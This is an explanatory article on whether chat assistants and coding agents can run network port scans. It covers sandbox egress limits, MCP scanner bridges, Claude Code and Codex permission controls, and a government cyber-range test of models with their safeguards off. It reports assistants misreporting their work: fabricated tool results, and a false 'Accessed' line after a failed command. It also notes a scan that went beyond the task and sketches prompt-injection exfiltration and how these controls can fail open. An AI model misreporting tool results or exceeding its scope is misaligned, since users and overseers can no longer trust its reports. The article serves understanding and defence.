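# Whether chat assistants can run network scans, and how they handle requests for offensive security work

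## What a network scan is, and what an assistant needs in order to run one

A network scan is an automated search for the computers on a network and the services they offer. The most common kind is the port scan, which attempts a series of connections to one computer to find out which services it offers. Administrators scan their own machines to keep an inventory, and attackers scan other people's machines to look for a way in. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude write text, but many can now also operate other software, such as a port scanner. Whether an assistant can scan a network depends on where its tools run, what the model will do with them, and what limits the companies and people behind it have set.

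### Addresses, ports and replies

Internet data reaches a computer through its IP address, a number that works much like a postal address. One computer often offers several services at the same address, such as a website and a remote login. Each service is a program that waits for connections on a port, and the port number distinguishes it from the others. TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections, has 65,536 ports. By convention, an unencrypted web server listens on port 80 and the remote-login service SSH on port 22.

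A port scanner probes many ports on one address and interprets the responses. The reference guide of Nmap, a free scanner popular with administrators and security testers, distinguishes six results, of which three matter here. A port is open if a program there accepts the connection. It is closed if the computer replies but no program is listening. It is filtered if a firewall or some other obstacle blocks the attempt, so the scanner cannot determine whether the port is open. Most filters drop the attempt without replying. The result depends on where the scan is run from, so the same port can appear open from inside the target's network and filtered from across the internet at the same moment.

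By default, Nmap tries 1,000 TCP ports on the host the user names. In the guide's sample scan of a practice machine that the project keeps online, 995 ports were closed, two were filtered and three were open, including those for a web server and remote login. The scan took a little over 14 seconds, with some extra work to identify the machine's operating system and software.

A scan needs no special equipment. Nmap's preferred method builds its own packets and needs administrator rights, but its fallback opens connections through the operating system, using the same system call as a web browser. The program must be able to connect to any address the user picks, and to a thousand ports on it, nearly all of which have nothing to do with the web. A tool that only fetches web pages can establish that a web server answers, but it reveals almost nothing about the other ports. A hosted code environment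 may be able to run a scanner, but the scanner can't reach outside computers if the provider has blocked connections to them.

That failure is easy to misread. If a firewall on the scanning side discards the attempts, the scanner gets no replies and reports "filtered". The user may then mistake a block in the assistant's own environment for a finding about the target. Human testers can face a related problem. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a 2008 handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that security controls on a third party's network may block test traffic without the testers knowing it.

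Port scanners identify hosts, ports and services but not vulnerabilities, and NIST points out that interpreting the results is less automated than scanning. A scanner may report a web server on port 80 merely because web servers usually use that port. More thorough tools connect to the service and read the identifying text it sends back, which a cautious administrator can alter.

### Scanning a target and looking it up

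Reconnaissance means gathering information about a target before testing or attacking it, and port scanning is only one way to do so. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a catalogue of attackers' methods, uses the term "active scanning" only for probing the target with network traffic. It lists searching public scan databases separately. Online services build these databases by continuously scanning the internet and publishing what they find, which often includes addresses in use, open ports and the greetings that servers send.

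A chat assistant that has only web search might return a correct list of open ports for a company's server without ever sending that server a packet. It would be repeating the results of someone else's scan, possibly an old one. So a correct list of ports is weak evidence that the assistant ran a scan.

NIST also describes passive discovery in a narrower sense, in which a program monitors a network's traffic and records which machines are sending it. This method sends no probes, but it takes longer than scanning, misses machines that send nothing during the monitoring, and usually requires the program to be inside the network. An assistant could do it only through a tool that somebody had already placed there.

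### From explaining a scan to running one

An assistant asked about a port scan may explain what one is, write a command that the user can run, run the command itself through a tool, or make up a scan report. Only running the command sends anything to the target. A made-up report can look just like a real one, because scan reports have a regular format that a language model can easily imitate.

Execution goes through a tool call, a structured request by the model that other software carries out. In Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page for developers, the company puts the point flatly: the model "never runs anything on its own". OpenAI's *Function calling* breaks the same cycle into five steps:

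1. The developer's application sends the model a prompt and a list of the tools on offer.
2. The model returns a call that names a tool and fills in its inputs.
3. The application executes the code.
4. The application sends the output back to the model.
5. The model writes its answer, or makes another call.

For a scan, the inputs would include the target's address and perhaps a range of ports. The software that receives them opens the connections, so the traffic comes from the computer running that software, not from the model. With Anthropic's models, that computer may be one of Anthropic's servers, which run its web search, page fetching and code execution, or a machine on the developer's side, which runs shell commands and any tools developers define themselves. The same model may therefore be able to reach an office printer from one product but not from another.

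Complaints about a scan usually go to the internet provider of the machine that sent it, according to Nmap's *Legal Issues*, a guide by the scanner's author. NIST tells testers to list in advance the addresses they will test from, so that administrators can tell the test from a real attack.

Language models that use tools are known to invent output. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey of such faults, uses the term "execution hallucinations" for cases in which an agent claims to have completed steps that it never performed. How often this happens depends a good deal on the software around the model. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined failed runs by 13 models. The share with fabricated tool use ranged from 0% for some models, including GPT-4o, to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. Much of the fabrication came from how the test software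 handled replies. In 462 of the proprietary models' 469 failed runs without a tool call, the model had written its tool request and its final answer together. The software gave priority to the final answer and ended the run before the tool could start, so the answer stated the result that the model expected. The interface also made a difference for open models. Qwen2.5-14B issued tool calls in 61% of runs in this set-up and in 93.5% through its native interface. These percentages come from older models in one set-up, so they do not show how often a current product would invent a scan.

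A blocked scan is more like a case where the tool runs but returns nothing useful. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested this case with questions that each required an exact value only a tool could supply. The model had to call the tool, but it received an unusable reply in place of the real one. Agents then asserted values that the tool had not returned. Prompt instructions helped when they named something the model could do instead of answering.

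A user can verify that a scan ran from the record of the tool call and its output, but not from the assistant's account of them. Anthropic's server-run tools, for example, return such a record. The target's administrator can also check independently, because many services log the connections that a simple scan makes.

### Four conditions

Before a chat assistant scans a remote network, four things have to be true at once.

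- The tool can reach the target. It must run on a computer that can open connections to the address and ports in question.
- The model agrees, which in practice means that it writes the tool call and not a refusal.
- The provider's filters allow it. The provider is the company that supplies the model, and it may run safety classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests or responses and can block them.
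- The operator's controls allow it. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the model with tools and sets their limits.

When the operator's application executes a tool call, it can first check the target address, then refuse the call or wait for a person to approve it. OpenAI also lets developers restrict a request to certain tools, or to none. Someone who runs an assistant with a command line on a personal laptop is both user and operator and can loosen these controls, but the provider's filters still apply.

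An assistant can meet some of these conditions and not others, so single observations are hard to interpret. A model may readily write a scan command but run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach, so its connections may never leave the sandbox. Similarly, a refusal in a plain chat window is poor evidence of what the same model would do with a working scanner and a documented assignment.

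### Permission, and why the packets do not show it

All four conditions can hold even if the target's owner never agreed to the scan. Authorisation is permission from a system's owner to test it, and scope is the set of systems and actions that the permission covers. Both ideas come from penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's agreement to find its weaknesses. Testers scan ports in the discovery phase, after they and the organisation have settled the rules and management has approved them.

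NIST says the plan should list the addresses that testers may examine and those they may not, such as that of a payroll database too important to risk, and state which activities the organisation permits and prohibits. If somebody else owns part of the network, that owner usually has to consent in writing too. Many tests also have rules of engagement, which NIST (2008), in a bulletin on the handbook, describes as detailed guidelines and constraints fixed before the test starts. These can authorise actions that an organisation's policies otherwise forbid, and NIST recommends involving lawyers whenever a test is intrusive. NIST rates the risk of identifying targets, which includes port scanning, as moderate and that of exploiting weaknesses as high. A scan can still use up bandwidth and slow a network.

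Authorisation can also be very short. Nmap gives anyone standing permission to scan its practice machine with Nmap, but this does not cover exploits or denial-of-service attacks, which try to knock a machine offline. The project asks for no more than a dozen scans a day.

A hired tester and an attacker can send exactly the same packets when they scan a network. Nmap's author says people scan machines they don't run to find a printer, check an online shop before entering card details, do research or prepare a break-in, among other reasons. The administrator of the scanned machine rarely knows the reason at the time, but it often becomes clear afterwards, for example when the scan is immediately followed by an attempt to exploit a weakness.

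A model asked for a scan is in much the same position as that administrator. It has an address and a sentence or two of explanation, and neither proves who owns the machine or what the owner has allowed. This is why scanning counts as a dual-use request, one that serves both defenders and attackers.

The law offers no general rule on unauthorised scans. The best-known American case, which arose from a problem of scope, involved Scott Moulton, who had a contract to maintain the emergency 911 system of Cherokee County, Georgia. In December 1999 he was connecting the system to a police department. The Register reported that he scanned the network because he worried the new link might expose the system, and that the scan reached a web server belonging to another contractor, VC3. The police arrested him. In November 2000, in the civil case between him and VC3, a federal court held that his unauthorised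 port scan broke neither the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act nor Georgia's own statute. The criminal case also eventually ended without a conviction, but according to Nmap his legal bills had reached six figures.

Courts elsewhere have both convicted and acquitted people for scanning. Nmap's author, a software engineer who tells readers to ask a lawyer, cites two cases. A Finnish court convicted a 17-year-old of attempted intrusion for port scanning a bank. In 2004, an Israeli judge acquitted a man accused of scanning the Mossad's website for vulnerabilities, and had some praise for people who do such things without malice. Internet providers may also forbid scanning in their terms of service, even where the law does not.

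Neither the American act nor Britain's Computer Misuse Act mentions port scanning, but both are worded broadly enough that they might cover it. Hrle, Milad and colleagues (2024), in *Just a tool, until you stab someone with it*, suggest that a later Supreme Court ruling narrowed the American act enough to exclude a scan done with no further intent. They also collected 414 pieces of advice from the discussion site Reddit and found no consensus on whether scanning is legal or how likely prosecution is. Most of the people giving advice thought the answer depended on other factors, usually permission.

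## What the code environments built into chat products can reach

Several chat products include a sandbox on the company's own servers, where the model can write a program, run it and read the output. Most users encounter it when an assistant turns a spreadsheet into a chart. A port scanner is also a program, so the sandbox is the obvious place for an assistant to run one. The scan can reach outside computers only if the sandbox has outbound access, meaning that programs inside it can open connections to those computers. Companies document this access unevenly, and much of what the public knows about it comes from users who have explored the sandboxes.

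### ChatGPT's container in January 2026

In *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) described a large upgrade to ChatGPT's sandbox that he could find no documentation for. The sandbox had previously run only Python directly. It now also ran JavaScript and Bash, the command language of most Linux machines. Willison got short test programs to work in nine more languages, including Ruby and C++. A free account had the same features.

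Willison thinks an agent with Bash can do almost anything a person could do by typing commands into the same computer. But this computer had no general connection to the internet, and code running on it could not make outbound requests.

ChatGPT could still install software. Pip and npm, the standard installers for Python and JavaScript, normally fetch code packages from public registries on the internet. Willison had ChatGPT explore its own environment and found that OpenAI had pointed both installers at an internal proxy, a go-between server that supplied the packages. The container's NETWORK setting was "caas_packages_only". Other settings referred to registries for Rust and Docker, although neither tool was installed in the container.

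ChatGPT could also use a separate tool to download a file from a public web address into the container. Willison tested it on a server that kept logs, which showed the request coming from a Microsoft cloud address in Iowa, labeled ChatGPT-User. When he asked ChatGPT to build a new address and download from it, the tool returned an error because the address had not appeared in the conversation. Willison thought this restriction was meant to stop malicious web pages from getting the model to put private data into an address and send it to an attacker's server. In a research note from the same day, Willison (2026) called the tool a "privileged fetching mechanism", since ordinary code in the container had no similar access.

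### A thousand ports from inside the container

Suppose a user asks this version of ChatGPT to run Nmap's default 1,000-port scan against the Nmap project's practice machine, and the model agrees. Finding a scanner would not be the obstacle, because even without Nmap, a short program in Python or C can make the connection attempts.

All 1,000 of the scanner's attempts fail because the container's network does not carry them to the target. If the user gave the target's name instead of its IP address, the scanner may stop even earlier, when it tries to look up the address. If the network silently discards the attempts, the scanner may report all 1,000 ports as filtered, which is more misleading than an explicit network error.

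The package proxy can't be used to reach the target, because it only supplies packages. The download tool does contact the target, but only to request a file from a web address that has already appeared in the conversation. Like any tool that only fetches pages, it could confirm that a web server responds and little else.

The container can, however, scan itself. The blog post *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system* (June 2024) found a web server listening on port 8080 inside an earlier version of the container, apparently so that OpenAI's systems could pass code in. A scan of the container's own address would have correctly shown that port as open, but it would have given no information about any remote network. Anyone shown a scan report from a hosted sandbox should therefore check which address it covers.

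### ChatGPT Chat and ChatGPT Work

The 2024 blogger tested the network more thoroughly than most. DNS lookups failed, and so did requests to public IP addresses. The blogger also guessed the address of a gateway on the internal network and could not connect to it on any port. The package proxy had appeared by January 2026 but may have gone by August. The AI Wire's *Simon Willison's hands-on test of ChatGPT Work* (2026), which summarizes a later post by Willison, reports that package installation in ordinary chats seemed to have regressed. An inspection is therefore reliable only for the account and day tested.

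The block on general outbound access lasted longer. In *ChatGPT 5.6 uses the offline Python/shell sandbox to do HTTP requests*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a paying user reported that the model repeatedly tried to fetch web pages with code in the sandbox during ordinary chats on 15 July 2026. Each attempt failed because the sandbox could not look up the website's name. A second user followed the same steps and got the same errors. A failed name lookup is weaker evidence of a block than the 2024 tests, because a scan of a numeric address needs no lookup.

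As of August 2026, OpenAI said on its help page *Data analysis with ChatGPT* that the Python environment "cannot make external web requests or API calls". Strictly, that covers only web traffic, but the inspections showed no sign that other traffic gets through.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work on 9 July 2026 as an agent mode for tasks that take many steps, alongside ordinary Chat. It has a cloud version and a version that runs on the user's own computer. *Understanding ChatGPT Work* (Willison, 2026) lists a code environment with internet access among the features that the cloud version has and Chat lacks. At the end of August, Work was available only to people paying at least $20 a month. Chico State, a Californian university, offers the product to students and staff, and in September its help page *ChatGPT Work* also described running code with internet access.

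Work therefore removes at least part of the obstacle that stops the 1,000-port scan in Chat. According to The AI Wire's summary, Work can copy code repositories, install software and contact outside services, under a default policy that appears to allow every domain. But these are mostly web tasks, so they don't show that a program can connect to any port. In *Unpacking ChatGPT Work*, Shlok (2026) examined the system from outside and found an isolated virtual machine with up to eight processors and 20 GB of memory, far more than a port scan needs, but did not report testing unusual ports. Work in the cloud is the ChatGPT environment most likely to be able to scan a remote target, but a successful web request from it would not prove that it can.

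Work also controls a Chrome browser, which runs on a separate service, not in the virtual machine. It loads pages, so it has the same limits as any other page-fetching tool. Shlok found that Amazon's US site rejected this browser, while the same task worked from a personal computer. Some targets evidently treat traffic from a data centre differently, and they could filter a scan from Work in a similar way.

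In August, Shlok reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman had confirmed a plan to merge Chat and Work by the end of 2026. Depending on how OpenAI merges them, the description of ordinary Chat as "offline" could soon be out of date.

OpenAI has other hosted agents with their own rules. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry from when GPT-5.1 was among the available models, describes that earlier agent mode as having a sandboxed terminal with "limited network access". In June 2026, OpenAI's document *ChatGPT agent* described the terminal as a tool for "supported commands", but its list of tools didn't specify them. In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, internet access is off by default once the agent takes over, though users can turn it on and restrict it, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. Whether ChatGPT can access the internet may therefore depend on which part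 of the product someone is using.

### Claude's network settings

Anthropic is more explicit about what its chat sandbox may contact. The table below lists the settings that owners of Team and Enterprise accounts can choose from, as given in Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* in November 2026. "Egress" means outbound traffic. The last column shows what each setting would mean for a port scan.

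| Setting | What code in the sandbox may contact | Likely result of scanning an outside server |
|---|---|---|
| Egress off | Nothing outside | Every attempt fails |
| Package managers only | Approved sources of software | Fails for any ordinary target |
| Package managers and specific domains | Those sources, plus domains the owner adds | Web requests to a listed target should work; other ports uncertain |
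| All domains | Everything except domains on Anthropic's legal blocklist | May work, depending on which ports the network permits |

The last two rows can't be more definite because Anthropic does not mention ports on the page. It calls "All domains" the riskiest option and describes it as "full internet access". A scan from Claude's chat sandbox is most likely to work with this option, if Anthropic means all kinds of internet access and not just web access.

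Individual users, including those on the free plan, have network access by default, but only for installing packages from approved sources. The approved list contains GitHub, the main registries for Python, JavaScript and Rust, Ubuntu's software archives, and two of Anthropic's own services. Ubuntu's archives include the network scanner Nmap, so Claude might be able to install it and still have no outside target it can reach.

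Enterprise accounts start with network access off. For Team accounts, Anthropic says in one place that access is off by default and in another that it is on for package managers. A scan of an ordinary outside server fails either way, but an administrator would have to check the setting to know which default applies. Connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking assistants to outside tools, work regardless of the network access setting.

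Hosted sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have separate controls from Claude's chat sandbox, so findings about the sandbox do not apply to them. These sessions have a default domain allowlist, which users can change by configuring a different environment.

### Why a permitted domain is not a permitted scan

A domain allowlist names the only internet domains that a sandbox may contact. Because of how such filters work, adding a company's domain to the list usually doesn't give the assistant enough access to scan that company's server.

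Anthropic's documentation describes a domain-name filter for Claude Code running on a user's own machine. Traffic from the sandbox goes to a proxy outside it, which lets a connection proceed if the requested hostname is on a list of allowed domains. The proxy does not inspect the contents of encrypted traffic. The filter in Claude's hosted chat sandbox may be built differently, but a port scan would work poorly through any filter based on domain names.

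A scanner may look up a domain name at the start, but it then sends all its traffic to the numeric address, so a filter that matches names may have no name to check. Names and addresses also don't correspond one to one, since one address can host many unrelated websites and one domain can use many addresses.

A web proxy can't relay the custom-built packets that Nmap uses when possible. A scanner that opens ordinary connections could go through a proxy if its software supported that, but the proxy would then be the machine trying the ports. The scanner may record a port as closed because the proxy refused the request, or report every port as open because the proxy accepts all connections before trying the target.

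A domain name also doesn't specify a port. Web requests normally use port 80 or 443, and an administrator who allows a website has those ports in mind. A filter might let other ports through, but a domain's being on the list doesn't show that it does. OpenAI advises users of cloud Codex to permit only the domains and "methods" they need. Methods are types of web request, such as reading a page or submitting data, and just trying to connect to the remote-login port isn't a web request.

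Companies mostly justify these limits as protection against data theft. In an attack known as prompt injection, hidden instructions in a file or web page can trick a model into sending private information to an attacker. In *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), the security company PromptArmor calls the allowlist the primary defence against this. It recommends exact domain names over patterns that cover a whole cloud service, because an attacker can rent a machine under the same parent domain.

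Limits on network access stop port scans largely as a side effect. An administrator who selects "All domains" so that Claude can collect data for a spreadsheet may also make scans possible without having considered them.

### Copilot, Gemini and Meta AI

Microsoft gives the clearest account of what its code interpreter can reach. The tool runs Python in Microsoft 365 Copilot and in agents that customers build with it. As of April 2026, the virtual machines it runs on allowed no inbound or outbound traffic, so it could not port-scan any remote target. Microsoft also monitors the code as it runs and ends the session if it detects suspicious activity, such as an attempt to gain extra privileges.

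Researcher with Computer Use, a newer Copilot agent, became available from 30 October 2025 to customers with access to Microsoft's Frontier programme, according to a Microsoft notice. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Expands Researcher Agent with Secure Computer Use*, by the analyst firm Futurum Group, describes a hosted Windows machine with a browser and a terminal. A network proxy checks whether outgoing activity matches the user's task and blocks harmful or unrelated web actions. A scan would need to get past that proxy, and the description doesn't cover how the proxy would treat a scan the user had requested.

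There is less evidence on Google's Gemini, and it is harder to date. Google Cloud's *Code execution* states that the Gemini API's code tool has a fixed set of libraries and that developers can't install their own. This limits the available software but does not by itself rule out a scan, since a basic one needs only the functions built into Python. *Introducing Code Execution* describes another Google developer product, a sandbox for agents, which has no access to the "host system's files, network, or metadata service". "Network" here could mean the developer's own network and not the internet as a whole.

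The Gemini app is separate from both of these products. DEJAN, a third-party blog, says the app runs code in an isolated container with no network access, where libraries are preinstalled or come from internal mirrors. If this is still accurate in late 2026, a scan from the app would fail just as it does in ordinary ChatGPT. A statement from Google would be much stronger evidence than the blog.

Willison has also found a remote Python sandbox in Meta AI. As the ChatGPT and Copilot sandboxes show, the fact that a sandbox can run Python does not establish whether it has outbound access.

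### What assistants claim about their own abilities

An assistant's own answer about whether it can scan a network is weak evidence. The model can draw on its training data, which may be older than the product, and on the provider's instructions and tool descriptions, which it can misread. Its answer may overstate or understate what it can do.

The 2024 blog post describes a case from 2023 in which ChatGPT repeatedly told a user that it could not write files outside a particular folder. The user then found that it could. Someone who had worked on the feature explained that OpenAI had instructed the model to stay within the folder because the product worked better that way, and that the model had wrongly treated this instruction as a technical limit.

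In June 2024, the blogger found that ChatGPT sometimes declined to run a harmless command that displays the current username, saying the environment did not allow system commands. In other chats it ran the same command. The blogger thought the difference was random. A single reply of "I can't run a scan here" could likewise reflect a real network block, a refusal by the model, or an error by the model about what its tools can do.

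The July 2026 forum post documents the opposite error. The user had asked about an Apple programming feature, and ChatGPT spent part of a run of more than seven minutes on code that could not reach Apple's website. It then displayed the line "Accessed Apple documentation JSON via curl" (curl is a common download program), although the log showed that the command had failed before retrieving anything. ChatGPT then fell back on its web search, which worked. After a failed port scan, a chat assistant could similarly present an old list of open ports from a web search as the scan's result.

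Assistants can also describe themselves correctly. Willison learned about the download tool by asking ChatGPT, then confirmed by experiment that the tool behaved as described. Both he and Shlok relied on models to help explore the products, so their findings vary in strength. The evidence is good where a command ran and its output survives, but a list of tools that the model wrote on request still needs checking.

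Willison recommends checking the execution log in ChatGPT's Activity panel, because the model can't fake the log, but its answer can describe commands that were never run. Some caution may be needed even there, since the false line in the Apple case was an activity statement. The useful parts are the command and its raw output, not the summary.

A log from the receiving computer is even better evidence. Willison had one for the download tool because he controlled the server that received the request. Someone testing whether an assistant's sandbox can scan outside computers could likewise have it scan a server they control, then check the server's log for connection attempts. An empty log doesn't prove that the sandbox sent nothing, because a firewall in front of the server may have discarded the attempts. It is much more convincing if the same server has already logged an identical scan from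 an ordinary computer elsewhere on the internet.

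## What assistants run when users connect their own tools

The network limits on a provider's sandbox don't apply to a computer the user supplies. If an assistant can pass instructions to a scanner on that computer, the scan can reach whatever the computer can reach. One common way to connect the two is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools, such as a scanner, and an MCP client is the part of the assistant's app that calls them.

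### The Kali Linux demonstration

Kali Linux's *Kali & LLM* (2026), a January blog post from the project behind an operating system for security testers, documents one such connection from request to result. The author asked Claude Desktop, Anthropic's app for personal computers, to port scan scanme.nmap.org, the Nmap project's practice machine. The work passed between three places:

1. Claude Desktop, running on a Mac, sent the request to the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on Anthropic's servers.
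2. Sonnet interpreted the request and returned a call to the scanning tool.
3. Claude Desktop asked the author whether to trust the MCP server and run the command, then passed the call to a separate machine running Kali Linux.
4. The MCP server on the Kali machine started Nmap, and Nmap sent the traffic to the target.
5. The output went back to Sonnet, which wrote it up for the author.

The target therefore received connections from the Kali machine, not from the Mac or from Anthropic. According to the post, the Kali machine could be in the cloud, perhaps closer to the target. A complaint about the scan would then probably go to the cloud company, which might not know about the assistant.

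The MCP server's log is better evidence than Sonnet's write-up. Nmap started at 14:21:25 and ran for 14 seconds, about as long as the sample scan of the same machine in Nmap's guide. The log also shows that Nmap tried to identify the software behind the open ports, although the author had asked only for a port scan. Either Sonnet or the MCP server's default settings added that step. It did no harm on a practice machine, but a paying client may not have agreed to it.

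Kali Linux's information page for *mcp-kali-server*, the software that made the connection, gives the package's installed size as 56 KB and describes it as a bridge to a Linux terminal that can run Nmap "or any other tool". Someone who installs it for port scans is therefore giving the assistant much more than a port scanner. In the blog post's example of a longer task, the assistant scans the host, reads the result and, if it finds a web server, looks for a security.txt file, where site owners tell people how to report vulnerabilities.

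### What one scan of a practice machine proves

A single success proves that the arrangement can work. On that day in January, Sonnet wrote the tool call, Anthropic's filters didn't stop it, the author, who wasn't paying for Claude, approved it, and the Kali machine could reach the target.

One run can't show how often Sonnet would agree. The target was also a very easy case. The Nmap project invites people to scan the machine, its name contains "nmap", and Sonnet has probably seen it in many tutorials. Sonnet may have agreed because it recognised the host, or it may agree to port scans of any address. A test on an unfamiliar server could separate these explanations, but the tester would need the owner's consent.

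The demonstration also stopped at reconnaissance, so it doesn't show how Sonnet would handle a request to exploit a weakness. Anthropic has released newer models since, and each may differ in which requests it refuses.

### The AI Security Institute's test of skill

Running Nmap once takes little skill. The best recent evidence of how much the strongest models can do with access to a network is the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026. The institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI models, builds simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. To break into one, a model has to plan the attack and recover from its own failures.

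In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range, The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended company network in which the institute had planted an attack path. Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range so far, has stronger security controls and simulates the IT network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. According to the institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim is to test whether models can find and exploit an attack path that nobody planted.

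The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute worked with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The table gives the results for the three OpenAI models the institute tested.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
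|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the institute's five months, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that the first is the time taken to pass a test and the second is the time taken to build it. Nobody has published a time for human attackers on the same range.

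How the two Astra models got in may matter more than their speed. According to the institute, they formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen any model do in its ranges before. They had only a high-level goal and no human help, whereas in the Kali demonstration a person had chosen the target and the task.

A model that can find an unplanned route through a hardened network has more than enough skill to run a port scan and interpret the result, so skill no longer determines whether the strongest models run one. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure doesn't imply that weaker models can't scan, since Sonnet 4.5 did so with an ordinary tool. The institute adds that Sol might have solved the range with more time, a larger budget or different prompting.

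### Why the result does not describe a consumer product

The AI Security Institute gave the models a network they could reach and tested them with OpenAI's cyber safeguards disabled, so that little except skill would limit them. The GPT-6.2 Astra tests began on 10 November, lasted four days and used a version that predated the public release. The institute says the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public use.

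OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into giving help it should refuse, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures come from hostile prompts, so they don't predict how the model would answer an administrator who asks for a port scan. GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk. OpenAI told The Guardian that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on higher-risk security help. OpenAI gives a more permissive version only to a smaller group of users it has vetted.

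Other conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding, so the test doesn't show whether the models would have avoided detection. A real team might have noticed the first scan. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They still had no login credentials, but they effectively started with a foothold in the network. The result is therefore better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the test.

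Thesis9 points out that Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users, which makes it harder to attack because there are fewer ways in, but easier because there is less to navigate. The models never had internet access. The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because it believes the models can do more than the range required.

An ordinary ChatGPT user has almost none of what the institute supplied. The safeguards are on, and code in the hosted chat sandbox can't make general outbound connections. A user who connects a scanner to the model gets around the network restriction, but the safeguards still apply.

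### How a coding agent decides whether to run a command

Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, can run commands on the user's computer, so they don't need a bridge like Kali's to start a scanner. The operator, who in a company is usually an administrator, sets the main limits on what they run.

If an employee asks Claude Code to port scan a server and the model writes the command, the software in Manual mode shows the command and waits for the employee to approve or reject it. In this mode, the software runs a fixed set of read-only commands, such as listing files, without approval, but Anthropic's examples of that set don't include a port scanner.

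The employee can approve the scan once, or tell Claude Code not to ask again. The second choice saves a rule that applies to future sessions in the same code repository. If the rule covers the scanner with any target, Claude Code will run later scans of other servers without asking, even if those servers belong to somebody else.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that auto mode had replaced Manual mode as the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. In auto mode, a classifier, not the user, reviews the agent's actions. The mode remains optional for Enterprise customers and for developers who use Anthropic's API, according to Hyrax, a software blog. A person with an individual subscription and default settings may therefore never be asked to approve a scan.

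Users and administrators can also write rules that allow a command, deny it or make Claude Code ask the user before running it. Claude Code applies deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, however specific each one is. If a security team denies all use of a scanner, it can't add an exception for its own test server, because the broader deny rule still applies.

Claude Code enforces these rules. An instruction such as "scan only the test server" influences what the model attempts, but Anthropic warns that it does not change what Claude Code allows. The rules compare the text of a command with a pattern, so they can miss the same program when it is run with a command that looks different. Anthropic calls attempts to restrict a command's inputs this way "fragile". A scan's target address is one of those inputs, so a text rule is a poor way to keep a scan within scope.

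If someone connected the Kali server to Claude Code, a settings file could allow or deny the server's scanning tool as a whole, but could not limit it to particular addresses. To set that limit, the operator can add a hook, which is their own program that inspects each tool call before it runs. A hook can block a call or force a permission prompt, but its approval does not override a deny rule.

### Sandboxes on the user's own computer

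A permission rule determines whether a command may start. A sandbox limits what a running command can access, and the computer's operating system enforces those limits on every program the command launches. The sandbox is on by default in Codex and off by default in Claude Code, according to the latest available versions of the companies' documentation.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (June 2026) states that Codex runs with network access turned off by default. On the user's computer, its sandbox usually confines it to the folder it is working in. If the employee asked Codex for the same port scan, the command could not reach the server unless Codex asked for and received approval to go beyond the sandbox. Users can change these settings, and what OpenAI calls "full access" removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. The scan would then run unless the model refused or OpenAI's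 filters blocked it.

In Claude Code, by contrast, a scan that passes the permission check runs with the laptop's own network access unless someone has enabled the sandbox. The sandbox has a domain allowlist and prompts the user when a command tries to contact a new domain. A port scan would probably fail there, as it would behind most domain-name filters. Claude Code may then ask to rerun the scan outside the sandbox. That request goes through the normal permission process, and an administrator can block such reruns entirely.

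Turning on one control can also weaken another. By default, commands inside Claude Code's sandbox run without an approval prompt, because the sandbox is meant to make the prompt unnecessary. According to Anthropic's documentation in May 2026, if the sandbox could not start, Claude Code would display a warning and run commands without it. Organisations could change the setting so that commands would not run at all in that case.

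The table sets out the defaults of both agents for a command that the model wants to run on the user's machine.

| Control | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Review before a command runs | On: a classifier on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans; auto mode is optional for Enterprise and API users | On when Codex needs to leave its sandbox |
| Sandbox | Off until someone enables it | On |
| Network access | Whatever the computer can reach, once the command passes review | Off |
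| Domain allowlist | Applies only with the sandbox | Needs setting up |
| Company-wide settings | Only if an administrator deploys them | Only if an administrator deploys them |

Claude Code's sandbox covers commands run through the computer's command line, but not tools that the user connects through MCP. In a setup like Kali's, even a strict sandbox on the Mac would not restrict the scan, because Nmap runs on another machine. The operator would have to limit that machine's network access separately.

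### Company-wide settings and logs

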